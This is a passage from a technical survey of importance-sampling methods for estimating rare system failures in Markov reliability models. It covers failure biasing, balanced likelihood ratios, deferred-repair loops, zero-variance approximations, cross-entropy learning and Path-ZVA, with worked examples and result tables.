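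A smaller ρ slows the growth, since an ordinary cycle multiplies the weight by 2/(1 − ρ). In the example this factor never falls below 2, because the equal shares in state 0 contribute a factor of 2 whatever the value of ρ. Nicola and colleagues report that tuning ρ by experiment can work when t is of the same order as the mean time to the first component failure, but they give no general rule for choosing it. When t is of a higher order, they report poor estimates at any ρ.

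### Estimating one cycle at a time

Returning to cycles avoids this problem, because the weight restarts at 1 in each cycle. Before the system fails, the chain visits state 0 a random number of times. Each visit leads to system failure with probability γ, so the number of visits is geometric with parameter γ. Each visit lasts an exponential time with rate Λ. The total time spent in state 0 is the sum of a geometric number of these times, so it is exponential with rate Λγ.

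The total time in state 0 therefore has exactly this distribution, and T_F can only be longer. This gives an upper bound:

$$\Pr[T_F\le t]\le 1-e^{-\Lambda\gamma t}.$$

Since repairs are quick compared with the time between failures, the system spends nearly all its time in state 0 and the bound is close to the true value. Estimating the bound requires only Λ, which is known, and γ, which takes about 2,700 cycles to estimate in the example. The same cycles can be used for every deadline. At t = 2,000 the bound is only 0.05 percent too high. At t = 10 it is 11 percent too high because it ignores the time between the first and second A failures, so forcing is still better for short deadlines.

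Nicola and colleagues also give a lower bound. As ε goes to 0, both bounds approach the true unreliability for deadlines comparable to or longer than the mean time to the first component failure. Nakayama and Shahabuddin first tried bounds from the general theory of rare events in regenerative systems, but these were close for only some deadlines. They then developed bounds that use the special structure of reliability models and are close over a much wider range. These bounds also extend to systems with other lifetime or repair distributions, provided the system still has a state from which it starts afresh.

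In *Using Regenerative Simulation to Calibrate Exponential Approximations to Risk Measures* (2018), Glynn, Nakayama and Tuffin use the exponential approximation to estimate risk measures of the time until a process reaches a rarely visited set.

J. A. Carrasco proposed a method in 1991 that needs no bounds. Nicola and colleagues describe how it estimates the Laplace transform of the unreliability and then inverts the transform numerically. The transform splits into cycle quantities by the same argument as the mean time to failure. With T₀ again the time of the first return to state 0, define

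$$a(z)=E\big[e^{-zT_F};\,T_F<T_0\big],\qquad b(z)=E\big[e^{-zT_0};\,T_0<T_F\big],$$

where each expectation counts only the cycles that satisfy the condition after the semicolon. The transform is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-zt}\,\Pr[T_F\le t]\,dt=\frac{1}{z}\cdot\frac{a(z)}{1-b(z)}.$$

For each value of z that the inversion algorithm needs, the program estimates the rare part, a(z), using failure biasing and estimates b(z) using direct simulation. Nicola and colleagues find the method somewhat tedious to implement but report good experimental results.

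### Lifetimes that are not exponential

Real components often wear out, so their hazard rate, the rate at which a component of a given age fails, changes with age. The list of failed components then no longer determines the probabilities of future events, so the program must also track ages and elapsed repair times.

Uniformization makes failure biasing possible in this setting. The program uses a constant β that the total rate of failures and repairs never exceeds, and generates candidate events from a Poisson process with rate β. At each candidate, it accepts a component's failure or repair with probability equal to the current hazard rate of that event divided by β. If it accepts nothing, the candidate is a pseudo-event and only the clock advances.

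To apply importance sampling, the program changes the acceptance probabilities. Suppose that β = 2, a repair is under way with hazard rate 1, and the only working component has hazard rate 10⁻⁴ at its current age. Before the change, a candidate is a repair with probability 0.5 and a failure with probability 0.00005. With ρ = 0.5, the program changes both probabilities to about 0.25. A repair then multiplies the weight by 2, a failure multiplies it by 0.0002, and a pseudo-event leaves it unchanged.

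The balanced version gives every working component the same chance of failing. While nothing is under repair, the program instead raises the total failure rate, which serves the same purpose as forcing. For example, it may raise the rate until the probability that some component fails before the deadline is 0.8.

Repairs that take a fixed time, or a uniformly distributed one, have no bounded hazard rate. The program can draw these repair times directly and use uniformization only for failures. A second method, exponential transformation, avoids the cost of generating many pseudo-events by drawing the time to the next failure from an exponential distribution with the accelerated rate. If h is the true total hazard rate and μ the accelerated one, a failure after time v contributes the factor

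$$\frac{h(v)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^v h(w)\,dw\right)}{\mu\,e^{-\mu v}}$$

to the weight, before the correction for which component fails. According to Nicola and colleagues, Heidelberger, Shahabuddin and Nicola proved in 1994 that all three versions have bounded relative error for the unreliability at a fixed deadline. The conditions include hazard rates that shrink like powers of ε, and probabilities of failure propagation that do not depend on ε.

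Long-run measures are harder to estimate, because the system no longer starts afresh when every component works. The components' ages differ each time and affect what happens next. Glynn, Heidelberger and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Estimation of the Mean Time Between Failures in Non-Regenerative Dependability Models*, still divide the run into cycles, each beginning when the last remaining failed component returns to service. If the starting ages follow their long-run distribution, the mean time between system failures is the mean cycle length divided by the mean number of system failures per cycle.

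The program first simulates the original system until the ages have settled. From each starting point, it then runs one cycle of the original system and several biased cycles. The original cycle gives a sample of the cycle length and the starting ages for the next round. The program uses the biased cycles to estimate the number of system failures. Since successive cycles are dependent, it averages them in large batches and treats the batch averages as independent when it computes a confidence interval.

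Glynn and colleagues ran 64,000 original cycles, with four biased cycles for each. One system had three components of one type and two of another, with a single technician, and needed at least one working component of each type. Every 99% confidence interval for this system was narrower than ±10%. At ε = 0.01, biasing typically reduced the variance by a factor of less than ten compared with direct simulation, but at ε = 0.0001 direct simulation produced no system failures. The shape of the lifetime distribution had little effect on the mean time between failures when the mean lifetimes stayed the same.

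Glynn and colleagues had no proof of bounded relative error for these long-run estimates, and Nicola and colleagues still knew of none in 2001. Nicola and colleagues cite an experiment on the computing system in which components wear out, with lifetimes drawn from a Weibull distribution. Making every component ten times more reliable reduced the unavailability about a hundredfold, but the 99% confidence interval barely changed, from ±9.9 percent to ±9.2 percent. Direct simulation of the more reliable system did not converge.

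## 1992 to 2006: high redundancy, slow repair and the schemes built for them

Balanced failure biasing does badly in two common situations. In the first, the system is so redundant that it fails only when many components are down at once. The relative error is still bounded, but the bound may be too large to be useful. In the second, technicians wait before starting a repair. This breaks the assumption that some repair is under way in every state except 0, and the variance can become infinite. Between 1992 and 2006, researchers developed separate remedies for the two problems.

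### Equal shares in a redundant network

Nicola and colleagues describe two affordable ways to make a system dependable. A designer can use very reliable components with few spares, or less reliable components with many. The theory of small ε suits the first design. Alexopoulos and Shultes (1998), in *The Balanced Likelihood Ratio Method for Estimating Performance Measures*, tested the second on a communications network with 10 nodes and 21 links. Each link has two identical components and works as long as one of them does. The network fails when no path of working links connects node 1 to node 10, which requires at least three failed links, or six failed components. A component fails every 33⅓ hours on average and takes 2½ hours to repair, and there are four technicians.

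Suppose first that the components are far more reliable than this, so that six failures in a row are the most likely way for the network to fail. Balanced failure biasing chooses among the links at random. With ρ = 0.5, the probability that a cycle begins with the six failures that take out one particular set of three links is about 4·10⁻⁸. Even if ten sets of three links could disconnect the network, the variance of one record divided by γ² would be about 2.5 million, and an interval of ±10% would take about a billion cycles. The number of cycles does not grow as ε shrinks, so the relative error is bounded. But direct simulation needs 384/γ cycles, which is fewer unless γ is below about 4·10⁻⁷.

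At the rates that Alexopoulos and Shultes used, component failures are not rare. With one component down, the next event is another failure with probability 0.75. On average, between three and four components are down, and a cycle takes about 45 transitions to return to state 0. Balanced failure biasing changes the weight at almost all of these transitions.

We can work out what this does to the variance. Let f_k be the original probability that the next event is a failure when k components are down. Detours from k failed components to k + 1 and back multiply the terms P(path)²/Q(path) in the second moment by at least

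$$\frac{f_k^2\,(1-f_{k+1})^2}{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

At ρ = 0.5, this factor is 0.364 for k = 1, 0.369 for k = 2, 0.332 for k = 3 and 0.241 for k = 4. Each factor is below 1, so repeating any one of these detours alone gives a finite sum, but the second moment also includes detours within detours. With four components down, a path can go to five and back any number of times, which multiplies the sum by 1/(1 − 0.241) = 1.32. With three down, every detour to four can include those higher detours, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.332 × 1.32) = 1.78. The same calculation gives 2.92 with two down. With one down, each detour contributes 0.364 × 2.92 = 1.06. A geometric series with a ratio above 1 diverges, so the variance is infinite.

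Other values of ρ are worse, because ρ(1 − ρ) is largest at 0.5. Shahabuddin's theorem still holds, since it concerns the limit in which components almost never fail during a repair, and this network is far from that limit.

### Failure-distance biasing

One remedy is to assign less probability to component failures that bring the system no closer to going down. J. A. Carrasco proposed failure-distance biasing for this purpose in 1992. The distance d(x) of a state x is the smallest number of further component failures that would bring the system down, so a failed state has distance 0. The criticality of a failure transition from x to y is d(x) − d(y), the amount by which the transition reduces the distance.

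As in ordinary failure biasing, the failure transitions in a state receive total probability ρ. The program then groups them by criticality and gives more of ρ to the more critical groups. Within a group, the simple version keeps the transitions' original proportions, and the balanced version gives them equal probabilities.

In the example system with two A units and five B units, state 0 has distance 2 because the system fails once both A units have failed. An A failure has criticality 1 and a B failure has criticality 0. If the more critical group always gets 90 percent of the failure probability and ρ = 0.5, the simulation takes the path of two successive A failures with probability 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, compared with 1/8 under balanced failure biasing. The variance of one record divided by γ² falls from 7 to about 1.5, and estimating γ to within ±10% takes fewer than 600 cycles instead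 of 2,700.

The distance counts failures but ignores how likely they are, so the scheme can favor unlikely paths to system failure. Nakayama's system has two pairs of components that fail at rate ε and a single component that fails at rate ε³ and brings the system down on its own. Because of the single component, state 0 has distance 1, and the scheme gives that component's failure 90 percent of the probability at the first step, although the pairs cause nearly all system failures. The relative variance is then about 43 in the balanced version, compared with 8 for plain balanced failure biasing.

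The same problem arises when one failure triggers others, because the distance does not account for this. According to Nicola and colleagues, the distance seems to reflect how close a state is to system failure only for balanced systems without failure propagation.

The distance is also hard to compute because it requires the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of component failures that bring the system down but would not if any one failure were removed. Finding all of them is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large system. Users therefore have to limit the number of cut sets they consider, which makes the distance approximate.

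An imperfect distance reduces efficiency but does not bias the estimate. The balanced version keeps bounded relative error, because Shahabuddin's theorem applies to it. The simple version can lose this property, as in an example by Nakayama that Nicola and colleagues cite.

Carrasco published a refinement for unbalanced systems in 2006. Reijsbergen and colleagues compared his published results with their own runs of direct simulation and balanced failure biasing, each lasting about two minutes. The two models are a fault-tolerant database with ten component types and a control system with 39. The table shows 95% intervals for steady-state unavailability.

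| Method | Database: cycles | Database: interval | Control system: cycles | Control system: interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 32 million | ±8.1% | 21 million | ±51% |
| Balanced failure biasing | 27,000 | ±14.9% | 3,000 | ±78% |
| Carrasco's 2006 scheme | 3.0 million | ±0.23% | 1.2 million | ±0.15% |

Balanced failure biasing was less efficient than direct simulation on both models because it took more computing time. On the database, its variance per cycle was about 350 times smaller, but each cycle took nearly 1,200 times as long. Reijsbergen and colleagues explain that a typical cycle with ρ = 0.5 is considerably longer than under the other schemes. A smaller ρ might have helped, but they did not report results for one. They call the comparison with Carrasco's scheme "at best indicative", as his runs used different software and hardware, and his control-system run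 took over five minutes. Hardware differences are unlikely to explain intervals 65 and 500 times narrower.

### Weights that cancel

Alexopoulos and Shultes's balanced likelihood ratio method prevents long cycles from making the weight unstable. Every repair follows an earlier failure, so at each repair the method multiplies the weight by the inverse of the factor from such a failure, and the two cancel. It does this with stacks, lists in which the program adds and removes items only at the top.

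1. When a component fails, multiply the weight by the usual factor P/Q and put this factor on a stack. Components whose failure rates have different orders of magnitude use different stacks.
2. To choose the next transition, give each repair its original probability multiplied by ℓ, the factor on top of the stack for that component. The failure transitions share the remaining probability.
3. When a repair finishes, multiply the weight by 1/ℓ and remove ℓ from the stack.

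The total probability of failures in state x is therefore

$$\rho(x)=1-\sum_{\text{repairs } x\to y}\ell_y\,P(x,y),$$

where ℓ_y is the factor for the component that the repair restores. It replaces the fixed ρ of failure biasing and depends on the history of the cycle.

For example, suppose that failures have total probability 0.02 whenever some component is down. The first failure of a cycle has factor 1. If a system failure requires two or more components to be down, every cycle that reaches one begins with two failures, so the program can make the second event a failure with certainty, which gives it a factor of 0.02. With two components down, the repairs together get probability 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, and the failures get about 0.98. A third failure has a factor of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. If a repair comes next, it multiplies the weight by about 49, which exactly cancels the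 third failure's factor.

The weight is always the product of the factors still on the stacks. If no factor exceeds 1, the weight cannot exceed 1, however long the cycle lasts. The variance per cycle is then never larger than under direct simulation, by the argument of Goyal and colleagues. In his 1993 thesis, Juneja had bounded the weights by choosing ρ suitably, but Alexopoulos and Shultes report that his method did not remove the difficulty with redundant components.

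The factors stay at or below 1 if the failures keep their original proportions, but equal shares can raise them above 1. In the example system, a first B failure has a factor of about 2 under equal shares, so the second rule would assign its repair a probability of about 2, which is impossible. A program needs an extra rule for such cases. Alexopoulos and Shultes state that their method has bounded relative error for balanced systems if failures keep their original proportions, and for any system if the shares do not depend on the failure rates.

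Alexopoulos and Shultes also developed a version that uses the structure of the network. At each step, the program finds the components on a minimum cut, a smallest set whose failure would disconnect the two nodes. It gives all the added probability to failures of these components and leaves other failures at their original probability. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the formula and the next sentence both support this reading.) The program needs only a list of the components that lie on some minimum cut, which is much easier to maintain than a list of all the cuts. They proved bounded relative error for this version only on balanced systems, because on others the shortest route to failure may not be the most likely.

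### Results on the network

Long cycles remain slow to simulate even when the weights vary little, so Alexopoulos and Shultes also started cycles from any state with exactly three failed components. The network visits these states far more often than state 0. The resulting cycles depend on one another, so Alexopoulos and Shultes chose the starting states and computed the confidence intervals much as Glynn and colleagues did for components that wear out.

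The table shows their results for steady-state unavailability, which is about 1.4·10⁻⁵. Efficiency combines variance and computing time, relative to direct simulation.

| Method | Cycles for the rare part | 90% interval | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 10 million | ±5.1% | 1 |
| Balanced failure biasing | 10 million | ±18.5% | 0.08 |
| Balanced likelihood ratios | 1 million | ±3.1% | 3.8 |
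| The same, with minimum cuts | 1 million | ±2.4% | 2.7 |
| The same, with cuts and cycles from three failures | 1 million | ±1.4% | 32 |

Balanced failure biasing needed about twelve times as much computing as direct simulation for the same reported precision. Its variance is infinite, so the reported ±18.5% does not measure its error and the true comparison is worse. Minimum cuts narrowed the interval but more than doubled the computing time, so they improved efficiency only when combined with the shorter cycles.

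Alexopoulos and Shultes then repeated the experiment with other failure rates. The efficiency of balanced failure biasing varied widely, although they describe its performance as roughly constant. The efficiency was 0.0008 with rates 10 percent higher than the original ones, 0.08 at the original rates and 1.5 with rates 9 percent lower. Such jumps are typical of a variance estimate that depends on a few very large weights. With rates about half the original, the efficiency settled near 5. At those rates, the method with cuts reached about 1,200 alone and about 2,800 with the alternative cycles. At the highest failure rates, the method with cuts alone was slower than direct simulation.

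Alexopoulos and Shultes (2001), in *Estimating reliability measures for highly-dependable Markov systems, using balanced likelihood ratios*, state that earlier methods give no benefit over direct simulation when redundancy is important. The results at half the failure rates suggest this is slightly too strong. On the redundant network that Nicola and colleagues describe, which has three kinds of link and five technicians, the new methods did better than direct simulation, but balanced failure biasing did not. On the computing-system benchmark, which fails after only two component failures, balanced failure biasing did better than balanced likelihood ratios without cuts.

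### Repairs that wait

Many operators do not repair a failed part at once. Under deferred repair, work starts only when a certain number of components are down, and under group repair the technician restores all of them together. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues note in *Rare event simulation for highly dependable systems with fast repairs* (2012) that these policies are attractive for large storage and computing systems that keep several spares running.

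While a failed part waits for repair, other parts can fail and be repaired many times, returning the system to the same state each time. Such a loop is a high-probability cycle if its probability does not shrink as ε goes to 0. The path-counting proof for balanced failure biasing does not cover systems with high-probability cycles.

The damage follows from the same calculation as for detours. If a loop has probability p under the original chain and q under the simulated one, each trip around it multiplies the path's term in the second moment by p²/q. If a failure path can include the loop k times, for any k, the second moment contains the series

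$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{p^2}{q}\right)^{k},$$

which is finite only if q is greater than p². For p = 0.98 and q = 1/4, each trip multiplies the term by 3.84 and the variance is infinite.

In 2018, Reijsbergen and colleagues experimented with a system that has five components of type 1 and two of type 2. The system fails when all the components of either type are down. Only one component of each type operates at a time, and the others are spares. The active component fails at rate ε/50 for type 1 and at rate ε for type 2. Repair of type 2 starts immediately and has rate 1. Repair of type 1 starts only when two components are down, and it restores all the failed components together.

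Suppose that one type 1 component has failed and is waiting for repair. No repair is under way, so the next event is a failure, which is of type 2 with probability 50/51, or 0.98. That component is almost always repaired next, which returns the chain to the same state. The loop ends when a second type 1 component fails, after 50 trips on average. On each trip there is a chance of about ε that the second type 2 component fails before the first is repaired, which brings the system down.

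Only one cycle in 51 starts with a type 1 failure, but these cycles go around the loop so often that they account for half of γ. Cycles in which both type 2 components fail at the start account for the other half. To leading order, γ is therefore 2 × (50/51)ε, or about 1.96ε.

With ρ = 0.5, balanced failure biasing takes the type 2 failure and its repair with probability 1/2 each, so q = 1/4. A run of 10,000 simulated cycles usually contains no system failure after more than five trips around the loop. Paths with at most five trips account for only 11 percent of their half of γ, so a typical run should give about 56 percent of the true value. At ε = 10⁻⁵, that is 1.1·10⁻⁵, while γ is 1.96·10⁻⁵.

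### Weaker biasing after a likely transition

Juneja and Shahabuddin presented a method for general repair policies at a conference in 1992 and a fuller theory in *Fast Simulation of Markov Chains with Small Transition Probabilities* (2001). Their central idea is to choose the new probabilities so that the variance does not build up around a loop.

Finding every loop in a large model would take a separate calculation. As Reijsbergen and colleagues describe it, the scheme avoids this by choosing the bias according to the previous transition. If that transition had a probability of order 1 or higher, the rare failures in the present state receive total probability ρ, as usual. If it had order 0, the chain may be in a loop, and the rare failures receive only a small constant δ. The simulated process is then no longer a Markov chain, but importance sampling does not require it to be one.

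The loop in the deferred-repair system shows how small δ must be. Suppose that the program keeps the original probabilities while the type 1 component waits, and applies δ only while the type 2 component is under repair. Then q is p(1 − δ), and

$$\frac{p^2}{q}=\frac{p}{1-\delta},$$

which is below 1 only if δ is less than 1 − p, the probability of leaving the loop. Here 1 − p is about 0.02, so δ = 0.01 works and δ = 0.05 would give infinite variance. Reijsbergen and colleagues point out that a good choice of δ therefore requires knowledge of the system.

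With a small δ, the scheme biases weakly right after the first failure of a cycle, even if no loop is near, because that failure also has order 0. With δ = 0.01, the simulation takes the short path on which both type 2 components fail at the start with probability 1/2 × 0.005 = 0.0025, compared with 1/8 under balanced failure biasing. That is 25 times in 10,000 cycles, and so small a sample alone gives an interval of about ±20 percent.

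The abstract of the 2001 paper states that the techniques have bounded relative error for chains with an attractor state. From every state, some path back to the attractor must have a probability that is not small. In a reliability model, the attractor is state 0. The deferred-repair system meets this condition because the loop ends with probability 1/51 on each trip, whatever ε is.

As an alternative for general repair policies, Juneja and Shahabuddin (2001) combined importance sampling with splitting in *Splitting-based importance-sampling algorithm for fast simulation of Markov reliability models*. In splitting, the program copies a run several times when it gets closer to the rare event and continues each copy independently.

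### The deferred-repair experiment

Reijsbergen and colleagues ran both schemes for 10,000 cycles at each value of ε, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. They also tried a harder variant in which system failure requires three failed type 2 components. In this variant the first type 1 component fails at rate ε and its spares fail at rate ε². The table shows the estimates with 95% intervals.

| System | ε | True γ (approximate) | Balanced failure biasing | Weaker biasing in loops |
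|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 10⁻³ | 1.91·10⁻³ | 1.17·10⁻³ ± 19.9% | 2.24·10⁻³ ± 20.5% |
| First system | 10⁻⁵ | 1.96·10⁻⁵ | 1.18·10⁻⁵ ± 19.7% | 1.72·10⁻⁵ ± 23.9% |
| First system | 10⁻⁷ | 1.96·10⁻⁷ | 1.14·10⁻⁷ ± 7.0% | 1.92·10⁻⁷ ± 23.5% |
| Harder variant | 10⁻³ | 5.0·10⁻⁴ | 2.9·10⁻⁶ ± 57% | 1.3·10⁻⁴ ± 29% |
| Harder variant | 10⁻⁵ | 5.0·10⁻⁶ | 4.1·10⁻¹⁰ ± 58% | 3.7·10⁻⁸ ± 80% |

On the first system, balanced failure biasing gave estimates of about 60 percent of γ each time, close to the 56 percent calculated above. The narrowest interval, at ε = 10⁻⁷, is the most misleading. Its width depends mainly on whether the run includes a failure path with many trips around the loop, and a run without one looks precise. Direct simulation gave an interval of ±54 percent at ε = 10⁻³ and produced no system failures at the smaller values of ε.

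The intervals for Juneja and Shahabuddin's scheme contain the true value in all three rows for the first system, and their width is close to the ±20 percent expected from the choice of δ.

These results are better than the published definitions imply. Under the paper's formulas, the two possible failures are equally likely while the type 1 component waits, so the loop has probability 1/2 × 0.99 = 0.495. The text instead gives δ², or 10⁻⁴, which does not follow from the formulas. With a loop probability of 0.495, p²/q is 1.94, so the variance would still be infinite and a typical run would again give little more than half of γ. The reported estimates would fit a program that kept the original probabilities in that state, because the loop would then have probability 0.97 and p²/q would be 0.99, just below 1.

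In the harder variant, δ would have to shrink along with ε to keep the variance finite. While one type 1 component waits, another fails at rate ε² and the active type 2 component fails at rate ε, so the chain leaves the loop with probability about ε per trip. It makes about 1/ε trips on average, or 100,000 at ε = 10⁻⁵. The variant also violates the attractor condition, because every path from the loop back to state 0 has a probability of order ε or smaller.

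At ε = 10⁻⁵, balanced failure biasing gave an estimate about 12,000 times too low, and the weaker biasing gave one about 140 times too low. Both intervals were far from the true value. Path-ZVA, the method Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed, was accurate on both systems because it finds such loops and solves them numerically before the simulation starts.

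## 2005 to the present: approximating the ideal change of probabilities

Failure biasing sets the probability of a component failure by a fixed rule. In principle, a perfect choice of Q exists, under which every cycle yields exactly γ and the variance is 0. Goyal and colleagues worked out such a choice for a two-component system in 1989. In a larger system, the perfect Q depends on the probabilities that the simulation is supposed to estimate. The methods in this section approximate those probabilities, either from the model or from trial runs.

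### The zero-variance probabilities

Let h(y) be the probability that the chain, now in state y, reaches a failed state before state 0. Set h(y) = 1 if y is a failed state, and h(y) = 0 if y is state 0, because the cycle then ends without a system failure. The ideal probabilities weight each transition by h of the state it leads to:

$$Q(x,y)=\frac{P(x,y)\,h(y)}{\sum_z P(x,z)\,h(z)}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability of system failure from x. It equals γ at the start of a cycle and h(x) in every later state. Each step therefore multiplies the weight by h(x)/h(y), with γ in place of h(x) at the first step. On a failure path through x₁, x₂, …, x_m the weight is

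$$L(\text{path})=\frac{\gamma}{h(x_1)}\cdot\frac{h(x_1)}{h(x_2)}\cdots\frac{h(x_{m-1})}{h(x_m)}=\gamma,$$

because h(x_m) = 1 and everything else cancels. The chain never returns to state 0, since those transitions now have probability 0. Every cycle ends in system failure and records γ, so a single cycle would be enough. The catch is that the program must know h for every state it might enter.

Q(x, y) is also the conditional probability that the chain goes from x to y next, given that the system fails from state x. The example system with two A units and five B units is small enough to compute these probabilities exactly. The table compares them with those under the two failure biasing schemes at ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5.

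| State | Next event | Ideal | Balanced failure biasing | Simple failure biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | A fails | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |
| All working | B fails | 7% | 50% | 99.6% |
| One A down | Other A fails | 95% | 25% | 0.1% |
| One A down | B fails | 5% | 25% | 49.9% |
| One A down | Repair | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Any choice of Q is a guess at these shares. Simple failure biasing assumes that all failures out of a state lead to states equally close to system failure, so only their original probabilities matter. Balanced failure biasing assumes that P(x, y)h(y) is the same for every failure, which would require h(y) to be inversely proportional to P(x, y). Both schemes also give repairs a share of 1 − ρ, even when the repair would end the cycle. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008) point out in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* that the older schemes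 are not designed to approximate the ideal probabilities.

### Guessing from the most likely path

L'Ecuyer and Tuffin replace h in the formula with a function v that is easy to compute. The estimate stays unbiased for any v that is positive wherever h is, so a poor guess only increases the variance.

Their first guess, v₀(y), is the probability of the single most likely path from y to system failure. Finding it is a shortest-path problem in which a step with probability p has length −log p. This guess is always too low, because it leaves out all other paths, and usually gets worse with distance from the failed states. Two corrections use a rough estimate of γ from preliminary runs:

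- v₁(y) = v₀(y)^α, where the exponent α makes v₁ equal to the rough estimate in state 0.
- v₂(y) uses an exponent that moves gradually from 1 near the failed states to α in state 0, so the correction is weaker where v₀ is already good.

They tested the guesses on a system with three component types and n units of each, with failure rates ε, 1.5ε and 2ε². The system fails when any type has fewer than two working units. Here v₀ is the sum of the probabilities of three paths, one for each type failing on its own. The table shows the variance of one record divided by γ², calculated from the variances they report for about a million cycles.

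| n | ε | Balanced failure biasing | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 1,900 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 225,000 | 44,000 | 81,000 | 4,200 |
| 12 | 0.001 | missed the main paths | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

In the last row, balanced failure biasing gave an estimate of 1.8·10⁻⁴⁰ for a probability of 3.9·10⁻²⁸. System failure requires eleven failures of one type, and at ρ = 0.5 the simulation produces such a path about once in 180 million cycles. A confidence interval of ±10% would need roughly 70 billion cycles, even though the scheme has bounded relative error on this system.

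The third row shows the limits of the new method. At ε = 0.1, component failures are common and many paths contribute to γ, so a guess based on three of them is poor.

The reported values of v₀ also seem to be wrong. At ε = 0.001, the guess for state 0 is too low by a factor of 5 with six units per type and by a factor of 11 with twelve, although the three paths should account for nearly all of γ. The variances are still small, so the method evidently works even with a guess this far off.

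On a version of the IBM computer system with γ ≈ 5.6·10⁻⁵, balanced failure biasing had a relative variance of about 18, in line with theory. With v₁ it was about 0.0003, so a single cycle estimates γ with a standard error of about 2 percent.

### Vanishing relative error

An estimator has vanishing relative error if its relative error goes to 0 as ε does. This is stronger than bounded relative error, and it means that the simulation becomes easier as system failure becomes rarer. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin give a condition for each property:

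- If v(y) has the same order as h(y) in every state, the relative error stays bounded. The most likely path alone is enough for this.
- If v(y)/h(y) goes to 1 in every state, the relative error vanishes. This holds when v(y) is the sum of the probabilities of all lowest-order paths from y to failure.

The second condition works because the weights cancel almost as well as they do under the ideal probabilities. On every main path, each factor is v(x)/v(y) up to an error that goes to 0, so the product is close to γ. The total probability that the simulation takes a main path also approaches 1.

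Neither form of failure biasing can achieve this. On the example system, the relative variance of balanced failure biasing levels off at 7.

A deadline makes the ideal probabilities depend on the time left as well as the state. De Boer, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2007) derived them for this case and approximated them by a power series, which gives bounded relative error.

In their 2012 paper on fast repairs, Reijsbergen and colleagues point out that a system can also be reliable because its repairs are quick, and that the proof for balanced failure biasing covers only low failure rates. The distinction matters when the deadline is fixed, as in their database benchmark, which has a deadline of five weeks, a repair time of one hour, and about six component failures on average before the deadline. The system therefore goes through several ordinary cycles of failure and repair, and the weights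 of balanced failure biasing become unstable under these conditions. Reijsbergen and colleagues used a path-based approximation designed for both kinds of system.

### Learning the probabilities from trial runs

A program can also learn Q from trial runs. The cross-entropy method picks, from a family of distributions, the one closest to the ideal in Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If every transition may have its own probability, the best Q(x, y) is the share of departures from x that went to y, counted over the trial cycles that ended in system failure, with each cycle weighted by its likelihood ratio. This share approaches the ideal probability as the number of trial cycles grows.

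The usual guarantees do not fit this method because Q is now random. Bounded relative error is a property of one fixed Q for each ε, but two runs of the same learning program give different Qs. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, illustrate the problem by estimating the probability, just under 1 percent, that an exponential variable of rate 1 falls below 0.01. The program samples from an exponential distribution with a higher rate, which it learns from 1,000 trial draws. Only about ten of these draws fall below 0.01, so the learned rate is unreliable.

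In 100 repetitions, the best learned rate was 158, close to the optimum of 160, and the worst was 492. The variance of the final estimator was 8.5 times larger in the worst case than in the best. (Tuffin and Ridder give a factor of 12, which does not match the variances they report.)

They therefore propose three versions of bounded relative error for learned schemes:

- **In expectation:** the average of the squared relative error, taken over the random choice of Q, stays bounded as ε goes to 0.
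- **Weak:** for any probability α below 1 there is a constant K such that, at each ε separately, the relative error is at most K with probability above α.
- **Strong:** the same, except that with probability above α the bound K holds at all values of ε at once.

The version in expectation also limits the total number of final cycles a user needs, because it controls the variance of the whole procedure, including learning. For reliability models, Tuffin and Ridder prove the weak version under two conditions. With probability above α, all the learned probabilities must be at least a constant fraction of their ideal values. The probabilities of loops must also shrink with ε.

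A transition that never occurs in a failed trial cycle gets a learned probability of 0. In the example system with one A unit down, the ideal probability of a B failure is about 5ε, so any fixed number of trial cycles will probably miss it once ε is small enough. The final simulation then never takes that transition, so its estimate is biased. The number of trial cycles must therefore grow as ε shrinks, and the three definitions do not count this effort. Tuffin and Ridder acknowledge that a truly robust method would also keep this effort bounded.

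### Path-ZVA

Path-ZVA (zero-variance approximation), which Reijsbergen and colleagues published in 2018, computes its guess from the model instead. It works for any Markov chain whose transition probabilities have orders in ε. Unlike Carrasco's failure distance, it doesn't need a list of minimal cut sets. The method has five steps.

1. **Assign orders.** The user chooses ε. The program writes each transition probability as a factor times a power of ε, and chooses the smallest whole power for which the factor is larger than ε. With ε = 0.001, for example, a probability of 2·10⁻⁵ becomes 0.02ε and has order 1.
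2. **Search forward.** Starting from state 0, the program visits states in increasing order of how rare they are to reach, using a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It stops once it has visited every state that is no rarer, in order, than system failure itself. Call these the relevant states. States one step outside this set form its border.
3. **Remove loops.** If the search finds a high-probability cycle, the program solves a small system of linear equations for where the chain goes when it leaves the loop. It then replaces the transitions inside the loop by direct jumps to those states, which leaves γ unchanged.
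4. **Search backward.** Starting from the failed states, the program computes v for every relevant state. It treats border states as if the system had already failed there. This greatly overstates their danger but does little harm, since any path that reaches the border already has a higher order than the main paths.
5. **Simulate.** Among the relevant states, the program uses the zero-variance formula with v in place of h. If the chain leaves them, the program goes back to the original probabilities for the rest of the cycle.

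The reduction in work comes from the second step. Carrasco's fault-tolerant database has about 15 billion states, but only 87 are relevant and 1,060 are on the border. His control system has 1.9 trillion states, of which 116 are relevant and 2,928 are on the border. In a highly redundant system this reduction disappears, because system failure has such a high order that most states are easier to reach than failure. For the network that Alexopoulos and Shultes studied, the set of relevant states is still very large. In such systems, the many paths just above the lowest order can also together outweigh the main paths.

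Choosing ε in the first step takes judgment. If ε is so small that all transitions have order 0, the program treats the whole chain as one loop and tries to solve it numerically. If ε is just below 1, the program concentrates on the single most likely path and neglects others that are almost as likely.

### Two ways to compute v

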